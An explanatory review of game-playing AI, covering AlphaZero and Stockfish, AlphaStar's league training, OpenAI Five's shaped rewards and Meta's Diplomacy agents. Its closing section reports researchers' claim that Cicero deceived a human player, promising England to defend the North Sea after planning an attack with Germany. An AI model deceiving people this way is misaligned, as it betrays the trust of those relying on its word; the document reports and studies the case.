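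AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. These times are a poor measure of how quickly it learns, because 5,000 TPUs were generating the games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate the first four hours' worth. People supplied the rules of chess and a way of encoding the board and the moves, but no piece values, opening moves or advice about king safety. During training, AlphaZero came to play each of the twelve most popular human openings without having seen a human game.

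In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 by 64 points to 36 without losing a game. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* that the results by themselves were not particularly meaningful. He said contributors had put a lot of work into the code that decides when to spend more time on a move, and the fixed minute per move made it useless. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on more processor threads than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, which stores positions already examined, was too small. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions. He also thought AlphaZero could have played better with more work, and called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because the programs ran on such different hardware.

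A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a longer match under conditions close to those of the TCEC. According to ChessBase, Stockfish now had endgame tables and a larger hash table.

| | First match, 2017 | Main match, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 8 |
| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44, one per core |
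| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Elo lead implied by that share | 100 | 52 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. Both changes may be partly due to the longer thinking time, which helps both sides avoid mistakes. But AlphaZero still won clearly. It also won shorter matches against the newest development version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and against Stockfish 8 when AlphaZero had a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Together these matches resolve every complaint except the one about hardware. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, each roughly comparable to a high-end graphics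 card, and Stockfish cannot use such chips, so their hardware could not have been made equal.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network made up the difference by concentrating the search on the most promising lines. One reason they give for replacing alpha-beta search is that a neural network can badly misjudge an occasional position. Alpha-beta assumes best play by both sides, so one position that the network overrates by two pawns can determine the value of a whole line. AlphaZero averages its evaluations, so the same error in one of a thousand positions raises the average by only 0.002 pawns.

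The algorithm also worked for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, where AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. "General" here describes the algorithm, since DeepMind trained a separate network from random weights for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. Silver and colleagues suggested that the method might work for any game of perfect information, in which both players can see everything relevant. They acknowledged that systems highly skilled at one task still often failed when the task changed slightly.

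### A learned evaluation inside a hand-built search

Romstad had feared that hobbyists could never afford the hardware to train such a program, though he thought a network of volunteers might manage it. Volunteers did manage it with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns as AlphaZero did, from practice games played on their computers. In 2020 it beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of an online championship, as Doggers reports in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. That summer Stockfish won the TCEC final between the two engines by 53.5 to 46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation, so two and a half years after the first AlphaZero match, the hand-engineered approach was about level with the self-taught one.

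In August 2020 Stockfish's contributors added a second evaluation called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which shogi programmers had developed. Its inputs describe where the pieces stand, and a typical move changes only a few of them, so the program can keep most of the sums in the network's first layer and correct them for the piece that moved. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside alpha-beta search. The network learned to predict the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches.

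The 93-point gain in the Fishtest example came from this change. It is the cleanest comparison in the chess record because both versions used the same search and differed mainly in their evaluation. The network roughly halved the number of positions searched per second, as Copeland notes in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but the engine still became much stronger. This result also weakens the case for replacing alpha-beta, since a network's occasional large errors evidently did not prevent the two from working well together.

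The hand-written evaluation then disappeared in stages. For a time Stockfish used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, because the older method was faster and good enough in other positions. The Chess Programming Wiki records a gain of about 20 Elo points from this mixture. As the networks improved, the older method became a burden. Contributors deleted it in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

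For Stockfish 14, Leela's developers provided billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish's contributors trained their network on these together with billions of their own engine's evaluations. The network in Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. In effect, a small network now learns from the large self-taught one and evaluates positions for a search that people wrote.

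### The leading engines in 2026

Stockfish leads computer chess. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won the final, held from January to April 2026, by 59 points to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. This was its twelfth title in a row. The runner-up was Reckless, a newcomer by Arseniy Surkov that had kept Leela out of the final. A selection of Stockfish's finals, with scores calculated from Chessdom's record, shows how the rivalry developed.

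| Final | Stockfish's evaluation | Opponent | Score for Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to February 2019 | Hand-written | Leela | 50.5–49.5 |
| May to July 2020 | Hand-written | Leela | 53.5–46.5 |
| August to October 2020 | Hybrid | Leela | 54.5–45.5 |
| August to October 2023 | Network | Leela | 52–48 |
| June to September 2025 | Network | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
| January to April 2026 | Network | Reckless | 59–41 |

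The margins don't measure progress consistently. Leela improved over the same years and runs on graphics processors, and organisers reduce draws by choosing opening positions that favour one side. Under those conditions, a score of 59% corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. Leela may also be closer to Stockfish than its absence from the final suggests. A forum thread, *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), reports that it scored 50% against Stockfish in the preceding league, but over only a few games.

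| Program | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | Rules of chess, in search and test games | Game results, for accepting changes | None in the evaluation; an opening book in some matches | Evaluation features, alpha-beta search, many chess-specific search rules |
| AlphaZero | Rules of chess, in practice games and search | Win, draw or loss | None | Network and search shared with shogi and Go, encoding of board and moves |
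| Stockfish 19 | Rules of chess, in search and test games | Leela's evaluations, for training; game results, for accepting changes | None reported | Network inputs and design, alpha-beta search, many chess-specific search rules |

### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, uses chess and Go to argue that building human knowledge of a task into an AI program helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. He says breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, search and learning, which keeps improving with more computing power. His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available were constant. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.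 The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning by self-play added to search.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that these successes still relied on human ingenuity, applied to different parts of the work. Image-labelling networks work well because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People also choose the network for each problem, prepare the training data and increasingly design chips to suit. Brooks wants all of this work counted alongside the money and electricity a method uses, and he doubts that computing will keep getting cheaper as it used to.

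The history of Stockfish's evaluation supports Sutton. Experts had refined it for years, but a learned network beat it by about 90 points when introduced, and three years later the hand-written evaluation no longer made the engine stronger. Sutton's account of Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue relied on massive search, but its evaluation used features handcrafted by grandmasters, so its victory depended on both search and built-in knowledge. Hand engineering also hadn't levelled off before learning overtook it. The hand-written Stockfish was still improving in 2020, when it beat Leela. One reason is that Fishtest uses large amounts of computing power to sort good human ideas from bad ones. Sutton contrasts knowledge with computation, which leaves little room for combining them in this way.

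The search is a bigger difficulty for Sutton. Stockfish's search is full of rules that make sense only in chess. Leela has the more general design, but it has lost every TCEC final it has played against Stockfish since mid-2020. Sutton could answer that his lesson concerns the long run and that a learned search may yet win. That is possible, but without a time limit, no tournament result could count against the claim.

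Brooks's account fits Stockfish 19 well. Its developers removed some redundant inputs about threats and added new ones describing pairs of pawns, so people still decide which aspects of chess the network receives as input. The account fits AlphaZero less well. AlphaZero's designers did a great deal of work, but they used the same network design and almost all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Human effort put into a learning algorithm, rather than into the values of chess pieces, can be reused for other games. Brooks adds up human ingenuity without making this distinction, which matters most for whether a method extends beyond the task it was built for.

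His point about cost has held up in part. AlphaZero needed thousands of specialised chips, but volunteers trained Leela, and by 2021 Stockfish's contributors could train a good small network in a couple of hours, using billions of positions that other programs had already evaluated. Tesauro's warning that a learner may not be able to practise as easily outside games applies to both approaches, since Fishtest also needed tens of thousands of games to judge a single change.

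## StarCraft II and Dota 2: self-play with human help

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, take turns and choose among at most a few hundred moves. The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 have none of these features. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2. Both learned largely through self-play, but with much more human help than AlphaZero had.

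### What the video games add

In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races, gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and loses when all of their buildings are destroyed. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. In both games, players act simultaneously in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings.

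| | Chess | Go | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices at each step | About 35 | About 250 | About 10²⁶ | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Length of a game | About 80 moves | About 150 moves | Thousands of actions | About 20,000 steps |
| Hidden information | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The figures for StarCraft II come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), and the others come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The number for StarCraft II is so large because each action specifies what to do, which of perhaps hundreds of units should do it, where, and when to act next.

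Long games make it hard to work out which of thousands of actions led to a win. Hidden information also makes it hard to search ahead. A chess program receives the exact position and can compute where each move leads, but in StarCraft the enemy's army may be hidden from the program. The networks in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five choose each action directly from their observations so far, without searching ahead during play.

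### Why self-play can go round in circles

Self-play assumes that a version that beats the previous one has improved overall. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program always plays rock. A new version trained to beat it will always play paper, and the next will always play scissors. The fourth will always play rock, so it will be identical to the first even though each version always beats the one before it.

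StarCraft has similar circles. To simplify, an early attack beats a player who spends everything on the economy, a strong defence beats the early attack, and a player who builds up the economy eventually overwhelms one who spent resources on defence. Players often have to commit to a plan before they can see their opponent's.

One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which each new version trains against all earlier versions in equal proportion. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. Paper is still the best reply to a pool of one rock and one paper, so the third version plays it too. Scissors then does as well as paper. If the program switches moves whenever there is such a tie, the pool contains four rocks, five papers and three scissors after twelve versions. Over time the pool approaches a third of each, the mixture that no opponent can exploit.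 But in a large game, the learner wastes much of its practice on old versions that it beats almost every time.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's training chose opponents according to how much trouble they caused. If A is the learner and B is a stored opponent, the chance of A playing B was:

P(B) = (1 − w(B))^p / Σ (1 − w(C))^p

Here w(B) is A's win rate against B, and the sum runs over all stored opponents C. The exponent p sets how strongly the choice favours harder opponents. If p is 2 and A beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games, it plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these practice games. An opponent that A always beats gets no games.

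The league had twelve learners of three kinds:

- Three main agents, one for each race, played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against stored players chosen by the formula. The rest were against strong exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. They did not have to play well against anyone else.
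- Six league exploiters trained against all stored players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The system regularly added frozen copies of the learners to the pool, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. Each time it stored a copy of a main exploiter, it reset that exploiter to its starting network so that it would look for a new weakness. Wang and colleagues' adversary similarly looked for weaknesses in KataGo, but after KataGo had been trained.

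Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in smaller experiments, with one map and one race. Ordinary self-play was rated almost as high (1,519) as a mixture of self-play and the formula above (1,540). But it was more prone to forgetting, which the ratings don't show. Its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

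In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved only main agents. The league therefore seems to have kept its main agents from cycling through strategies, although it could test them only against strategies that its own exploiters found.

### What AlphaStar took from people

AlphaStar used human games in three ways. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22%. Reinforcement learning then penalized it when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. Finally, the main agents often received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. Each strategy was recorded as a list of the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything that appeared later.

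Another small-scale experiment shows how much each of these contributed. The scale gives 0 to a bot that never acts.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "Very Easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
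| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the learner was weaker than the easiest built-in bot. A learner that started from imitation scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised its score by another 380. Human games therefore helped most by continuing to influence what the program tried.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will lose more often at first because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well, so the program goes back to ground units. This problem was less severe in Go, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed a version that had started from human games. The experiment doesn't prove that StarCraft II requires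 human data, though, because the run was much shorter than AlphaStar's full training and other kinds of reward might have helped.

On StarCraft's public server, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. The researchers limited its actions per minute and its view of the map to try to make the games fair. Its best rating, 6,275 with the Protoss race, was slightly below the 6,334 they calculated for Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author. AlphaStar was about as good as a professional, a weaker result than AlphaZero's in chess.

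The final version played only 30 games with each race, under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. An earlier version, playing under looser restrictions, had won all ten games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz. But a prototype with a limited view then lost to Komincz.

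### OpenAI Five and its shaped rewards

OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a separate copy of one network, which had about 159 million parameters. In training, it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to prevent the forgetting that AlphaStar's league also addressed. It learned without imitating human players, but its designers used *reward shaping*, which gives a learner points for intermediate results that usually lead to success.

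The team chose these rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota. A win gave every hero on the winning side 5 points. A hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost 1 point for dying, and destroying a tower gave everyone on the hero's side between 2.25 and 4.5 points. Because heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, the program reduced rewards by 40% for every ten minutes played, except the reward for winning. It also subtracted the opposing side's average reward from each hero's reward, which made the rewards zero-sum.

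A setting that the researchers named *team spirit* determined how much the heroes shared:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Here ρ is what a hero earned, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is team spirit. Suppose that early in a game one hero gains 3 points for collecting 500 gold and then loses 1 for dying, while its four teammates earn nothing. The hero's total is 2 and the team's average is 0.4. With τ at 0.3, the hero receives 1.52 points and each teammate 0.12. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.4. The researchers began with a low τ, so that each hero got clear feedback on its own actions, and raised it to 1 during training.

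Shaped rewards can differ from the real goal. A team member discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it hardly changed the shaped reward.

OpenAI also tried a small run that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. The agent learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. A player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games. An agent could therefore learn to play Dota reasonably well through self-play without human games or shaped rewards, unlike AlphaStar's equivalent in StarCraft II. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show why. For example, the Dota run still used hand-written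 rules for buying items, and its starting conditions were randomised to encourage exploration.

### Scripts, restrictions and network surgery

OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy and keep, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and how to use the courier that delivers items. The training system varied the purchases at random, using statistics from human games, to prepare the network for opponents who bought different items. Berner and colleagues report that this was the only use of human game data.

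The game and the training code changed constantly during the ten-month project. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so the researchers transferred the trained network into the new version, a process they called *surgery* and performed more than twenty times. To add an input describing when a certain monster would return, for example, they set the new input's weights to zero. The network then behaved exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the input during training.

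After beating the world champions, OpenAI trained a second network from scratch in the final version of the environment. This run, named Rerun, took two months and about a fifth of the first run's computing, and it won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five. Surgery had apparently left the original network at a disadvantage. The comparison also shows how much the researchers' work during the first run contributed to the final result, since Rerun started with the environment, code and training settings they had developed by then.

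Even so, OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the system was playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. By the time of the championship match, updating the original network had taken 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, which is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second would do in 770 days. This excludes the computing used to run the practice games, which was larger.

### Matches and public games

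| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese players | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

Some of OpenAI Five's early defeats came when other people chose its heroes. OpenAI (2018) reports that in the game OpenAI Five lost on 5 August, the audience had picked its heroes to make it lose. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a third party provided the line-ups for the two losses on 22–23 August. Against OG, OpenAI Five chose its own heroes, using its estimated chance of winning with every possible pair of teams. The two games against OG are also a small sample. Irpan (2019)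 notes that OG ranked only about eleventh in the world by then, though he doesn't think this matters much.

A few days later OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and without these its win rate was 99.0%. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat it, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

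One team won ten games in a row by *split-pushing*, in which players attack different parts of the map and avoid large battles. This fits Berner and colleagues' account of the system, which relied heavily on fighting as a group. Early in training, its five heroes stayed together on one side of the map. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for leaving assigned areas, but they later found that it had made little difference.

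WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off learning during the event. A strategy that worked once could therefore work again. The high win rate shows that most people could not find such a strategy in a few days. It is weaker evidence of how many such strategies existed, because the event was a much less thorough test than training a program specifically to beat OpenAI Five.

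### Comparison with hand-written bots

Hand-written bots had been much less successful in these games than in chess. Vinyals and colleagues report that no StarCraft bot had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, although the best could take tens of thousands of actions a minute or see the entire map. DeepMind (2019) puts the built-in Elite bot at around gold-league level, far below Grandmaster. An early version of AlphaStar, trained only by imitation, beat it in 95% of games.

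The comparison is less informative in Dota. OpenAI wrote its scripted bot as a reference point for ratings, and the bot could beat beginners but not amateurs. Unlike Stockfish and the StarCraft bots, it had not gone through years of competition.

| Program | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft competition bots | The game; simulated fights in some bots | Usually none for learning | Recorded games in some bots, for choosing what to build | Rules for most decisions, often with search |
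| AlphaStar | StarCraft II, with 16,000 matches at once per learner | Win or loss, plus rewards for following human strategies | 971,000 replays and the strategies in them | Network, league, summary of strategies |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 with 17 heroes and some items removed | Win or loss, plus shaped rewards | Only statistics used to vary purchases | Network, purchases, ability order, courier control, randomised training |

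Search may be one reason for the difference from chess. Much of Stockfish's strength comes from looking ahead, which requires a fast and exact model of what each move does. Without such a model, programmers of a StarCraft bot have to write down good decisions directly, for far more situations than they can foresee. Learning avoided that work, but AlphaStar still used human knowledge in the form of replays, and OpenAI Five in the form of rewards and scripts.

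### Smaller budgets and other games

Later researchers kept the league's basic design but made it more efficient, as they tried to get similar results with less computing. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft II league that generated practice data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30 of the speed. It still started from human replays. A network trained to imitate them beat the Elite bot in about 90% of games when training gave some replays more weight than others, but only 68% without this weighting. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave the league's exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses, and trained agents to adapt to their opponent during a game.

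Moving to a different game is a harder test, and neither original paper reports trying it with a trained network. The evidence on smaller changes is mixed. OpenAI Five usually adapted smoothly when Dota's publisher changed the rules, but only with further training. When StarCraft's publisher replaced some of the maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's evaluation, the researchers did not retrain it and used only the four maps that had stayed in the game. OpenAI (2019) found that OpenAI Five could play with human teammates in a rudimentary way without being trained to do so, although its teammates in training had always been copies of itself.

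The learning methods transfer to other problems more easily than the trained networks do. OpenAI used its Dota 2 training platform for a robotic hand, and Vinyals and colleagues argue that league training would suit any game with several players. They add that AlphaStar's imitation requires many human examples, and that people needed to know StarCraft to decide how to summarise a strategy. Berner and colleagues suggest that their approach could solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams if computers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once.

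## Diplomacy: playing with people, not only against them

Berner and colleagues made their suggestion only for zero-sum contests between two teams. The restriction has a mathematical basis. In such a contest, each side has a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, and suitable forms of self-play approach it. This is no longer guaranteed when there are more than two sides or when their interests partly coincide. A program can then play very well with copies of itself but badly with people. Researchers at Meta encountered this problem in the board game Diplomacy and solved much of it by using records of human games.

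### The minimax guarantee

Suppose an attacker can strike a northern town worth 2 points or a southern town worth 1. The defender can guard only one of them, a guarded town yields nothing, and both sides choose at the same time. An attacker who strikes north one time in three gains 2/3 of a point on average, whatever the defender does, because the attacker takes the southern town two times in three if the defender guards the north, and the northern town one time in three if the defender guards the south. The defender can hold the attacker to that average by guarding the north two times in three.

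In 1928 John von Neumann proved that these two amounts are equal in every finite zero-sum game between two players:

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

Here x and y are the players' strategies, which may mix actions at random, and u is the first player's average gain. This is the *minimax theorem*. In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, a player with a minimax strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent. Some games have several such strategies, but each gives the same guarantee, so a program can learn any of them.

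Some self-play methods, including fictitious play, provably approach a minimax strategy, although practical training such as KataGo's stops short of it.

### Which side of the road

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 |
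| Keep right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a program starts by keeping right 55% of the time and trains with a copy of itself. Keeping right scores 0.55 on average and keeping left scores 0.45, so the program learns to keep right more often. That raises the average score for keeping right, until both copies always do it. If the program had started at 45%, it would have ended up always keeping left. Both versions get a perfect score in self-play, but the one that keeps right would score 0 in Britain. More training wouldn't help, because the program makes no mistakes in its own games and nothing in the rules favours either side.

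The guarantee can also fail when more than two players have conflicting interests. Suppose three players share one point and each names a partner. If two name each other, they split the point. Otherwise, everyone gets a third. The total never changes, but no player can secure any share alone, because the other two can always name each other. A player's result depends on what the others expect, as it does on the road.

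### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. All players choose their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another unit's move, even another player's, and winning is almost impossible without such help. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. In the *no-press* version, they can communicate only through their moves. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3% each.

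A support order works only if it matches the other unit's move exactly. So two allies who could attack in either of two places, or with either unit leading, face the same problem as the drivers.

Hand-written Diplomacy programs played far worse than humans, according to *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet to imitate more than 150,000 human games, and it beat popular rule-based programs. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA without human games.

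DORA learns in roughly the same way as AlphaZero but uses a different kind of search. On each turn, its policy network generates candidate actions for every player, and the search looks for an approximate *equilibrium* among them, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions, the candidates may never include a good one. In one position, only two of Austria's actions would dislodge a French unit, and random sampling would find one about once in a million attempts. DORA therefore also takes actions that already look good and tries changing the orders of neighbouring units.

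The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player variant, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top players of the variant, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. DORA scored an average of 87%, or 78% after a correction to reduce the effect of luck. This was superhuman, but DORA had not reached a minimax strategy, since another program trained to exploit it won about 90% of the games between them.

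In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that combines human data with search. The "human-start" program used DORA's basic learning method but began with networks trained on human games, and it kept taking its proposed actions from human play during training.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
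|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs differed only in their random starting numbers, but each did badly among copies of the other. A lack of skill can't easily explain this. It fits the road example, in which identical learners can settle on different conventions. The human-start program played far better with SearchBot than DORA did, but it still failed among copies of DORA.

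More players don't always cause this problem. Self-play from scratch reached superhuman level in six-player poker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this may be because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. The paper treats Dota 2 as a two-player game because teammates share all their information.

### A penalty for departing from human play

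Meta's next agents learned through self-play with a penalty for moving away from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give each player this adjusted score:

adjusted score = u(π) − λ × Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

Here π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected score against the other players' policies, and τ is a fixed policy trained to imitate people. The sum is zero when π equals τ and grows as they diverge. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed and each action a earns Q(a) on average, the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

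In the road example, suppose human records show people keeping left 95% of the time, but the program's copy currently always keeps right. With λ at 0.5, keeping left has a weight of 0.95 and keeping right a weight of 0.05 × e², or 0.37, so the program keeps left 72% of the time. Once its copy does the same, the next update raises this to 98%. With λ at 0.1, the score outweighs the penalty, and the program keeps left less than once in a thousand tries. A weak penalty may therefore leave the program with the wrong convention.

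A strong penalty also makes the program copy people's mistakes. The researchers' agent, Diplodocus, partly avoids this by using several values of λ. It predicts other players' actions with a mixture of high and low values, since some people play more skilfully than others. It then chooses its own action with a very low value, to find a strong reply to the fairly human play it predicts.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a no-press tournament with 62 people. The tournament also included two other programs, DORA and BRBot. BRBot was trained to exploit an imitation of human play. Each of the 200 games had one of these programs and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program.

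| Program | Games | Average score, with standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. DORA was about average among these players, although it had beaten top players in the two-player game.

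Starting from human play was not enough. An agent that began with human-trained networks and then learned without a penalty for departing from human play drifted away from it during training. In a separate test among a varied group of programs, that agent scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Experiments with AlphaStar also supported a continuing penalty. Human data mainly helped AlphaStar explore, whereas in Diplomacy it also determines which conventions the program learns.

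### Cicero and negotiation in language

Negotiation makes the problem worse, because programs that learn to communicate by talking only to each other tend to invent codes that people can't understand. Bakhtin and colleagues' program for the full game, Cicero, therefore used a language model trained on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from human Diplomacy games.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do, using the penalty method with an imitation policy that takes the conversation into account. In one example, Cicero proposed ending a fight with England. It put the chance of an English retreat at 85% after a friendly reply, and the chance of an attack at about 90% after a hostile one. Cicero then chooses its own action and, for the player it is writing to, a plausible action that would help Cicero. The language model writes a message to fit this pair of actions, which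 the researchers call an *intent*. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would put Cicero at a disadvantage.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who were not told it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Each turn allowed only five minutes for negotiation, which may have hidden some of its mistakes.

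It is less clear how much the talking contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games in which copies of Cicero played with people. Cicero won 20, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games by chance. Cicero's suggestions changed people's plans 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. In a further 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and knows what moves to make.

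### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They designed its messages to match the action it planned for the current turn. But Cicero recalculated its plan after every message and did not have to keep its earlier promises.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), called Cicero an "expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, planned with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the area. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. Mike Lewis, a member of Cicero's team, had said that Cicero doesn't intentionally betray people but sometimes changes its mind. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the example, because Cicero made the promise to England after planning the attack.

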